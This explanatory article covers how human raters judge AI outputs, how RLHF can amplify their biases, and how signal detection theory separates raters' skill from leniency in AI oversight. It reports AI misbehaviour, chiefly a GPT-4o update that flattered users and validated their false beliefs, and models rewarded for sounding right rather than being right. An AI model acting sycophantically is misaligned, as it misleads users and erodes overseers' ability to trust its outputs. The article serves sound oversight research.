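# Which human raters can tell good AI behavior from bad, and why expertise may not predict it

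## What are people asked to judge when they rate AI behavior?

A rater is a person who judges what an AI system writes or does. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay raters to compare answers, mark them acceptable or not, and check the work of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Companies use some of these judgments to train the model, and others to measure how it behaves or to review a particular piece of work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgments at every stage, from curating the training data to overseeing a system while it works, and argue that researchers have barely examined how people form those judgments.

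Raters can mistakenly pass an output that is wrong or harmful by the standard in use, or flag one that is acceptable by that standard. People differ in how often they make each mistake, and a rater who rarely flags acceptable outputs may just have a habit of approving whatever they see.

### The main rating tasks

In the format most common in training, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, for example, Lambert shows two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Raters often also record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers then tend to discard the strength and keep only the winner. Even when both answers are wrong, the rater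 still has to pick the less wrong one, so a record of good pairwise choices is weak evidence that the rater would have noticed the flaw in a single answer.

In pass/fail tasks, raters judge that directly. Chatbot users do so with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but without a stated standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a stricter version, a DeepMind project in which raters judged whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice.

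In scoring, raters give each answer a grade, often from 1 to 5. A rubric is a written list of criteria for the grade, sometimes with a separate score for each. Coyne notes that helpfulness, for instance, splits into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A fluent answer that gets a tax deadline wrong could earn a 5 for coherence and a 1 for correctness, a difference that a single overall grade would hide. Some teams later convert scores into pairs by matching the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

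Reviewing an agent means judging a course of action. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked raters whether agents' plans were safe or unsafe. An unsafe plan might have a household robot heat soup in a microwave with a metal spoon still in the bowl, and the reviewer has to find that one unsafe step among the safe ones. On the detailed unsafe plans, the most common verdict among three unaided raters was right 89.7% of the time.

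### How verdicts become habits

A language model fresh from its initial training predicts text, and it reproduces the patterns of its training data, including the harmful ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the dominant method for changing that. Coyne breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one rater judged the same output, the developer merges their verdicts, for example by majority.
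3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second program that gives any output a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

From the third step on, the reward model replaces the raters and scores outputs that none of them saw. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' preferences, but their errors still affect the trained model.

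The usual recipe for a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does nearly always. Suppose a user states a false belief, and answer A agrees with it while answer B corrects it. If raters pick A 60% of the time, the formula puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the model started out giving A and B equally often, it now gives A 60%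 of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 5, and about 98% at β = 10.

Careless mistakes, such as sometimes clicking without reading, move the 60% toward 50%. This shrinks the gap in scores but does not reverse it, so with enough data the developer can still tell which answer raters prefer. If raters consistently favor the wrong answer, more data only makes the reward model more likely to favor it too.

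Shapira and colleagues also looked for this tilt in existing reward models. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each user's message, and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. The team then generated batches of answers and kept only the highest-scoring answer from each batch. With larger batches, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. Selecting for high reward can therefore make a model more truthful when the reward model scores corrections higher. But because the experiment starts from finished reward models, it cannot show how much of the tilt came from raters and how much from the reward models' trouble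 recognizing a correct answer.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. The small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users, launched the update, and began to withdraw it within days. The testers' vague complaint proved a better guide than the users' approval, but this single incident does not show that expert testers are usually right when they disagree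 with users.

Hiring several raters for each item helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when working conditions affect every rater's judgment, the raters may all share the resulting bias, and checking how often they agree will not remove it.

### Ground truth

Scoring a rater requires a ground truth, which is whatever verdict researchers have decided to treat as correct. A program can sometimes supply it by checking the answer to a math problem, as it can for many such problems, or by checking whether every sentence of a goldfish poem starts with the letter g, one of Lambert's examples, but it can't settle whether the poem is charming.

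Most safety-relevant questions need people to supply the answers at some point. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing test sets and kept those with expert-backed labels or curated answer keys that were at least 90% accurate. That threshold is sensible, but it allows up to one label in ten to be wrong, and a rater who correctly disagrees with a wrong label is marked as mistaken.

Coyne sorts questions by whether they have a correct answer and what that answer depends on. Some have an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, and Coyne would put these to people with relevant knowledge. For others, such as whether it is offensive to repeat certain song lyrics, the answer depends on what a community thinks, so the natural raters are a representative sample of that community. Others have no correct answer,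 such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne leaves these largely to the company that makes the product.

One request can involve more than one of these categories. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne treats whether to answer the question as a political decision that calls for democratic input. On questions of value, a rater can be wrong only relative to a chosen standard, and people disagree about whose standard to use.

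### Three meanings of expertise

"Expert rater" can mean at least three things, and a person may be an expert in one sense and a novice in the others. In the medicine question, a pharmacist has domain expertise, meaning they know the subject well enough to recognize a wrong dose on sight. Someone who has graded thousands of chatbot answers has practice at rating and knows the instructions and the awkward cases, but may know no pharmacology. A third person might be familiar with AI and know that language models can invent a convincing reference to an article that does not exist, so they would look up the source before believing the dose.

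Published studies and company reports do not always make clear which kind of expertise they mean. OpenAI's "expert testers" are experienced model designers who know the company's written standard for model behavior, so their expertise is in AI. Shi and colleagues recruited their 416 raters through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants, from a pool of people who do AI tasks. This suggests experience with rating or similar work rather than knowledge of a particular subject. Coyne argues for choosing qualified raters for factual questions, where "qualified" means knowing the domain. A finding about one of these groups does not necessarily apply to the others.

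### Raters and red-teamers

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that its developer can find and fix the weakness. A rater judges whether a given answer about a drug dose is right, while a red-teamer might pose as a nurse and rephrase the question twenty times until the model recommends a dangerous amount. OpenAI lists red teaming separately from expert testers' hands-on sessions and from the collection of user feedback.

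The roles of rater and red-teamer overlap in practice. Somebody has to judge whether what a red-teamer finds is really a failure, and in some training setups the same person talks with the model and picks the better reply. But the two roles are hard to assess in the same way. A developer can give a rater a hundred answers with known verdicts and count the mistakes. Counting the failures a red-teamer missed would require a list of all the failures there were to find, which nobody has.

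### When the model knows more than its judges

As Lambert states, RLHF relies on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. This is true for many requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, is concerned with cases where human rating fails. Its research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, describes a model that produces text, code or actions. Each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it at the time. One or more raters, perhaps with help from other AI systems, say which outputs they prefer, and these preferences are used to train the model. The agenda also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters or their AI assistants do, which makes its outputs hard to judge. In AISI's example, a model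 writes a program for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Raters in that position still have to answer, so they will rely on whatever cues they have. AISI observes that people without expertise can judge human experts' trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether similar cues exist for AI. A rater who knows little can still be useful if the cues are reliable, but if they aren't, training rewards the model for sounding right. AISI also lists sources of systematic error other than missing knowledge, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Specialists can have all of these too, which is one reason hiring people with better credentials may not be enough.

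Raters who know less than a model can still be useful. The study by Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items, chosen partly because AI models often got them wrong. The most common verdict among three unaided raters was correct on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. But on 12.7% of the items, the humans were right and Sonnet was wrong. Their verdicts could correct errors that the model could not have corrected by itself, provided someone can work out when to believe the humans.

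Scientists have long tolerated unreliable judges because later work tends to expose earlier mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety cannot rely on later correction in the same way, since an overly optimistic assessment of a system could lead to its release before anyone notices the error.

AISI expects that people auditing AI agents will often check unfamiliar code in a stream of actions that are nearly all harmless, and that their attention will drift. An auditor who approved every action would be right almost every time but would miss all the harmful ones.

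## How can skill at telling good from bad be separated from a habit of accepting?

A rater who approves everything can score a high percent correct when most outputs are sound. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s in statistics and the study of perception, replaces that one score with two. Sensitivity is how well a rater separates flawed outputs from sound ones. The threshold is how much evidence of a flaw the rater needs before flagging an output.

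### Four outcomes

The theory fits any task in which someone must decide between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses. Researchers call one of the two possibilities the signal. Here the signal is a flaw, so each verdict has one of four outcomes:

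| | Rater flags it | Rater accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Two textbook terms can mislead here. Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. They call an observer who reports signals freely "liberal", but in this setting that observer is a strict rater.

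Two numbers summarize the table: the hit rate (the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the rater flags). The other two shares follow by subtraction. Measuring both rates requires both flawed and sound outputs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees only those 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person may have an excellent memory, or may have amnesia and a habit of saying yes. Similarly, if a developer tests raters only on flawed outputs, a rater who flags everything gets a perfect score. Wixted calls testing with only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in research.

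Suppose rater A flags 90% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones, while rater B flags 60% and 10%. A catches more flaws but raises false alarms four times as often, and it isn't obvious from the raw rates which rater is better.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater, which we can picture as a position on a line. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies a lot, since an odd phrase can make a correct answer look wrong and a tired reader can miss an error. Wixted traces the idea of such variation to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels heavier on one lift than on the next because the nervous system is noisy. In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound outputs and another for flawed outputs, with the same width but centered at a higher level of suspicion.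 The rater picks a point on the line and flags every output beyond it.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. A d′ of zero means that flawed and sound outputs look alike to the rater. *Computing dprimes and betas*, a help page from the MRC CBU, a British brain-research unit, repeats a suggestion that values up to 2 are typical.

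We can't observe these curves directly, but we can use z-scores to work out where they lie from the two rates. On a bell curve with its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies left of the peak, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function NORM.S.INV computes z(p).

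The z-score widens differences between rates near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by only 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10. This matches the model, in which a rater who already catches most flaws has to improve a great deal to catch the last few.

Now measure everything from the peak of the sound curve. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve beyond the rater's flagging point, so that point lies at −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the part of the flawed curve beyond the same point, so the flawed peak lies z(hit rate) further along. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the peaks:

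d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The threshold, c, is how far the flagging point lies from the midpoint between the two peaks:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A rater with c = 0 has no bias toward flagging or accepting. A positive c means leniency, since the rater needs more evidence before flagging, and a negative c means strictness.

For rater A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51. For rater B, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is again 1.53 and c is +0.51. The two raters are equally good at telling flawed from sound, and differ only in that A flags more readily.

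Simpler corrections for guessing don't separate skill from threshold. One common score subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 0.50 for both A and B. But a third rater with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would flag 78% of flawed outputs and 22% of sound ones, for a score of 0.56. That rater looks more skilled than A and B, though only the threshold differs.

### Base rates

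The base rate is the share of outputs in a set that are flawed. It has a large effect on percent correct:

| Base rate | Rater A | Rater B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 63% | 87% | 90% |
| 1% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

When 10% of the work is flawed, A judges 90% of the flawed work and 60% of the sound work correctly, so A's overall accuracy is 63%. B's is 87%. Someone who accepts everything would score 90% with no skill. A manager who ranked these people by accuracy on ordinary work, where flaws are uncommon, would put the most lenient first.

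### The best threshold

A threshold can still be better or worse for a given job. If ten of 100 outputs are flawed, A misses one flaw and wrongly flags 36 sound outputs, while B misses four and wrongly flags nine. Choosing A over B therefore avoids three misses but adds 27 false alarms, so A is the better choice if one miss does more damage than nine false alarms.

The general rule uses a quantity called β, the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the sound curve at the rater's flagging point. It tells us how many times likelier that degree of suspicion is when the output is flawed. For two bell curves of equal width, the algebra reduces to

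ln β = c · d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives the value of β that gives the best result on average. If we count correct verdicts as costing nothing, it is

best β = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best c is the logarithm of the best β divided by d′. If 10% of outputs are flawed and both errors are equally bad, the best β is 9, and the best c for someone with A's and B's sensitivity is about 1.43, which is very lenient. A rater at that threshold catches only a quarter of the flaws, flags 1.4% of sound outputs, and is right 91% of the time. So even at the best threshold, a rater with this respectable sensitivity is only about one percentage point more accurate than one who approves everything.

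Accuracy is rarely all that matters. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best β falls to 0.45 and the best c to −0.52, almost exactly A's c. If a miss is four times as bad, the best c is 0.53, close to B's. We can't say whether A or B is too strict or too lenient until someone decides how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face opposing pressures. Weapons are very rare, which favors a lenient threshold, but missing one can be a disaster, which favors a strict one. People reviewing AI agents for rare, harmful actions face much the same problem, and they probably won't find the best threshold by themselves. Landy reports that in experiments, people move their thresholds in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not far enough, and that they do badly when one kind of item is much rarer than the other.

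An automated checker's alerts change the odds that an output is flawed, so a reviewer who applies the same threshold with and without an alert is wasting information. In its 2023 analysis, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* shows that the best policy is to keep two thresholds, one for outputs with an alert and a more lenient one for those without. Suppose half of the outputs with an alert are flawed, against 2% of the others. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an output are equally bad, the best threshold β is 1 for outputs with an alert and 49 for the rest.

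### ROC curves and confidence ratings

If a rater with fixed sensitivity gradually became stricter, going from flagging nothing to flagging everything, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would rise together. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each level of strictness gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a rater with no skill, the curve is a straight diagonal from the corner where both rates are zero to the corner where both are 100%. Greater skill bows the curve toward the corner of perfect performance. Raters A and B are at different points on the same curve.

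The area under the curve (AUC) measures sensitivity as a single number that doesn't depend on where the rater put the threshold. It is the probability that the rater is more suspicious of a randomly drawn flawed output than of a randomly drawn sound one. It runs from 0.5 for no skill to 1 for perfect separation, and is about 0.86 for both A and B.

Researchers don't have to persuade a rater to change thresholds in order to draw the curve. They can ask for confidence. Suppose one rater sorts outputs into "fine", "doubtful" and "flawed", with these results:

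| | "Fine" | "Doubtful" | "Flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Sound outputs | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If we count only "flawed" as a flag, this person has rater B's rates, 60% and 10%. If we also count "doubtful", they have rater A's, 90% and 40%. A six-step scale gives five such points. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that joining the points with straight lines underestimates the area, which comes to 0.83 in this example. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve based on the bell-curve model instead.

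Confidence ratings can also be used to check whether the two bell curves have the same width. There is good reason to doubt that they do for AI outputs. Flaws range from glaring errors to a single wrong digit, so raters' suspicion may well vary more among flawed outputs than among sound ones.

When the two curves differ in width, d′ depends on how strict the rater is. Suppose the flawed curve peaks two units above the sound one and is twice as wide. A strict rater who flags anything more than half a unit above the sound peak has a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, for a d′ of 1.25. A lenient rater who flags only outputs more than two units above that peak has rates of 50% and 2%, for a d′ of 2.0. The lenient rater appears far more skilled, even though both perceive outputs identically.

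Researchers can't learn this from plain accept-or-flag verdicts, as Stanislaw and Todorov note. With confidence ratings, they can convert the pair of rates at each confidence level to z-scores and plot them. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed one. A slope near 1 supports using the ordinary d′, but in the example just given the slope would be one half. The area under the full ROC curve stays the same wherever the rater draws the line, and Wixted considers it the more robust measure for applied work.

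### Rates of 0 or 1

A rater who catches all 20 flawed outputs in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. This often happens when tests are short and items are easy. One standard correction, called log-linear, adds 0.5 to the rater's counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound outputs. A score of 20 out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%, with a z of 1.98. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this method apply it to every rater, including those with no extreme rates. Another common correction changes only the extreme rates, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20.

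Either way, the size of the correction depends on how many items the test has. A perfect record on 200 flawed outputs gives a corrected z of 2.81. Some of the difference between two excellent raters may therefore come from how many items each saw.

When rates are close to 100%, it can also be hard to separate skill from strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than people, review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a long account of how carefully an AI system had verified them. Across the five models, the hit rate was 99.3% without such an account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But in the model most affected, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

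Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold moving toward suspicion. The two rates alone don't settle whether they are right. If we enter the hit rate as 99% in both conditions, the threshold, c, does drop, from about −1.3 to −2.0, but sensitivity, d′, also falls, from 2.1 to 0.6. The models' stated reasons support the interpretation better. In 98% of the catches, the models named the requirement that the recommendation had actually broken, which is hard to reconcile with indiscriminate rejection. Any test of people could easily add a question asking raters where the flaw is.

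### Pairwise choice

When a rater sees two answers and must pick the better one, there is no option to accept both. Leniency has nowhere to act. If one answer is flawed and the other sound, the rater compares two levels of suspicion and picks the answer with less of it. The average difference between them is d′. Because both levels vary, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

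proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ reverses z, turning a point on the line back into a proportion. Raters A and B would both pick the sound answer about 86% of the time. This equals the area under their ROC curve, so percent correct is a reasonable score for pairs, even though it is misleading for single outputs. The Bradley–Terry model used for reward models has the same structure, with a slightly different curve in place of Φ.

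Pairwise choice removes bias from leniency but not from position, although researchers often call it free of bias. Landy notes that participants commonly favor one of the two positions. A rater with a d′ of 1.53 who treats the left-hand answer as one unit less suspicious than it looks would be right 96% of the time when the sound answer is on the left, and 65% when it is on the right. If developers place the sound answer on each side equally often, they can detect this preference and recover the rater's underlying skill by applying the d′ formula to the left and right results.

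A preference for polish is harder to remove. Suppose that fluent, confident writing makes an answer look one unit less suspicious. When the flawed answer is the polished one, our rater again gets 65% right, and swapping the positions changes nothing because the flawed answer is polished in either position. If polish is worth two units, the rater picks the flawed answer 63% of the time. The problem would show up in a test where polish and correctness vary independently. If the sound answers were also the well-written ones, the test would hide the problem and overstate the rater's skill. AI judges have similar habits, and Chen and colleagues list position and length among the judges' known biases.

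### The case for analyzing oversight this way

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that researchers should use signal detection theory to study human oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries require people to oversee AI in high-risk settings, to reduce the harm from inaccurate or unfair outputs. They argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting such errors. Detection depends on sensitivity and on the tendency to report an error given the evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one.

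Separating skill from habit is useful because poor sensitivity and a badly set threshold need different remedies. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, and remedies based on that diagnosis would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. In 1949 the radiologist L. Henry Garland noted that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later found that differing thresholds partly explained this. Radiologists then received instructions to go through all the images flagging freely, and to recheck the flagged ones using a stricter standard.

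*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that the design of an AI tool can shift people's thresholds while their overall performance looks unchanged. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They declared a theme present on weaker evidence than the group without AI, with c, the measure of threshold, lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on how the tool presented its advice. Neither accuracy nor d′, the measure of sensitivity, differed significantly between the groups, but each person did only 20 trials, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. People were also looking for themes in word puzzles, so this evidence about how advice shifts thresholds bears only indirectly on catching AI errors.

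Langer and colleagues extend the analysis to unfairness, where it is harder to apply because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. A verdict that is a hit under one standard may be a false alarm under another. Researchers on discrimination have long speculated about sensitivity and bias in these terms, but empirical work is recent. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes itself as a first step from such conceptual uses toward measurement.

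Detecting errors is only part of overseeing a system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require that the overseer also have the power to change what happens, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Even a reviewer with a d′ of 3 can't prevent harm without the power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat error detection as one form of effective oversight, alongside taking over when a system fails and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. These points qualify the original argument but leave it mostly intact, because the power to intervene is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it.

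Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking this. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment to test whether overseers catch a system's errors. Regulators could choose the cheaper checklist, but only the experiment measures error detection. The experiment takes money and expertise, and its results may not transfer to another workplace.

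### What a d′ score depends on

All of these measures need a ground truth, and mistakes in it distort the scores. A rater who flags 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 2.56. If half the items in the test set are flawed, the answer key is wrong about one item in ten, and the key's mistakes are independent of the rater's, the apparent rates become 82% and 18%, and d′ drops to 1.83. Shi and colleagues were willing to allow a 10% error rate in their answer keys. If the rater and whoever wrote the key share a misconception, the error can instead raise the rater's score, because the key marks their shared mistakes as correct.

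A d′ also belongs to a rater on a particular set of items. The same person may spot arithmetic slips at a glance and be close to guessing on security holes in code, and a test that mixes the two will give a figure that depends on the mixture. Chen and colleagues built their tasks so that the evidence against a bad recommendation was always on the screen, and they say plainly that their near-perfect hit rates tell us nothing about concealed errors. Comparing raters fairly means giving them the same items, or items matched for difficulty. (How many items a useful test needs is a separate problem.)

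Thresholds carry over from a test to everyday work even less well than sensitivity does. A test will often contain as many flawed outputs as sound ones, because an even split is an efficient way to measure how often raters flag each kind. Raters who notice the split will flag more readily than they would at work, where perhaps one output in a hundred is flawed, so the c from the test will probably make them look stricter than they usually are.

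Landy also cites evidence that people's thresholds drift within a block of trials, which makes raters look less sensitive than they are. Someone who worked like rater A in the morning and like rater B in the afternoon would have overall rates of 75% and 25%. The formula would give a d′ of 1.35, although the rater's sensitivity was 1.53 all day.

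## Do raters differ in skill, or mostly in strictness?

When 100 raters take the same test, some will score much higher than others. Skill and strictness may each explain part of the gap, but on a short test most of it can come from luck.

### Leaderboards that chance produces

Suppose 100 equally skilled raters review the same 20 flawed outputs, and each has a 75% chance of catching any given flaw. On average they will catch 15. Each has a 2.4% chance of catching 19 or 20, so about two will, and about four will catch 11 or fewer. A manager who sees scores ranging from 55% or lower to 95% or higher might have the top two train the others and let the bottom four go. But on a new set of 20 flawed outputs, each of those six would still catch 15 on average.

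Testing more raters turns up more who look exceptional. Each has about a 1 in 315 chance of a perfect score, so a company that tested 5,000 such raters would find about 16 who had apparently never missed a flaw.

Retesting the top-scoring raters on new items will show whether they scored well by luck, but the retest also has to include good outputs to distinguish skill from strictness.

### Taking luck out of the scores

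Researchers can estimate how much of the spread is real without retesting anyone, because the size of the chance part is predictable. If raters catch a share p of the flaws on average, and each of them sees n flawed outputs, then approximately

variance of scores = variance of true ability + p(1 − p) / n

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. With p at 0.75 and n at 20, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points. Suppose the actual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Subtracting the squares leaves 144 − 94 = 50, so the standard deviation of true ability is about 7 points. Luck accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. A rater who scored 95%, which is 20 points above the average, is therefore probably only about 7 points better than average, with a true rate near 82%.

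The formula treats all outputs as equally hard to judge. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, luck spreads the scores a little less than the formula predicts. In a single small study, the subtraction can give a negative number, which is one reason to pool many studies.

Random error also distorts the comparison between skill and strictness. The formula for c (strictness) halves the z-scores and the formula for d′ (skill) does not, so the same error moves d′ twice as far as c. For a rater with a true d′ of 1.53 and no bias, tested on 20 flawed and 20 sound outputs, the standard error is about 0.44 for d′ and 0.22 for c. Comparing the raw spread of the two measures therefore tends to overstate how much raters differ in skill.

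### Judging liars

Psychologists have argued over this problem in research on lie detection. In a typical study, people watch or listen to strangers, some of whom are lying, and decide whom to believe. A lie is the signal, and believing a statement corresponds to accepting an output.

People are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's first review, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), covered 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about +0.18, so the typical judge could barely tell lies from truths and tended to judge statements true.

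Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, examined 247 samples of judges to see whether some were much better than others at detecting lies. After removing the spread that chance would produce, they found that the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. Some judges will score high by chance even if all are equally skilled. If everyone has a true accuracy of 54% and judges 16 statements, about one person in 14 will get 12 or more right.

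Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who studied unusually accurate lie-catchers, objected that this research relied on student judges and low-stakes lies. A liar with nothing to lose may show no strain, and students have little practice at catching lies that matter. Bond and DePaulo published a reply to O'Sullivan and to Pigott and Wu, who had questioned their statistical method.

O'Sullivan's objection has some merit. If the lies leave no trace, even a gifted judge will score near 50%, so we can't infer much from a narrow spread about how judges would do with better evidence. A small standard deviation is also compatible with rare experts. If one judge in a thousand were truly right 80% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation would be only about 0.8 points.

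In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond looked for people who are exceptionally good at detecting lies. He showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, and set out to test any apparent experts twice, which guards against luck. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who had been more than 80% accurate in the first assessment. The result suggests that exceptional judges may exist, but two people are too few to justify expecting to find one in an ordinary pool of raters.

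How much of this carries over to AI depends on what the rater can check. The judges in these studies had only a stranger's words and manner, like a rater reading an AI agent's confident account of work that nobody can inspect. We should expect such raters to have low sensitivity, lean toward acceptance, and differ little in skill. Bond and DePaulo also found that how credible a liar seemed affected the verdict more than anything else about the exchange, which suggests that fluent text may mislead raters too.

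But raters can check many AI errors against a document, a calculation or a running program, and an AI can be wrong without lying. When raters can see such evidence, they can differ in skill.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave raters that kind of evidence. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and a claim about it, for example that a company's "Scope 3" emissions (indirect emissions other than those from the electricity it buys) were 533 in 2020. Participants either accepted the figure or flagged it as incorrect.

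The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions by hand so that they could control where the errors fell, and they scored the answers against labels that experts had agreed on (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025 preprint). They recruited US residents through Prolific. In the group that completed a survey first, the median person had done 523 earlier tasks on the platform. These people had plenty of practice at online tasks but probably knew little about carbon accounting.

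Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things.

The first was the quality of the AI's first three suggestions, which were either all correct or all wrong. Early errors made no meaningful difference to the seven judgments that followed.

The second was pay. Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. A larger reward for every correct answer might work better, so the result is weak evidence about pay in general.

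The third was the effort of correcting the AI. Some participants only had to click "incorrect", while others also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though that gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people more lenient without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That leniency would still be a problem wherever a missed error does more harm than a needless flag. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the figures and another fix the ones the first group flags.

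### Are AI skeptics better raters?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes toward AI and automation. The more skeptical ones missed fewer errors, but they also flagged more correct figures as wrong. They were still more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that skeptics detect errors more reliably.

Greater strictness alone could have produced that result. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those contained errors. A rater who flagged every table without looking would get 57% right, while one who accepted every table would get 43%.

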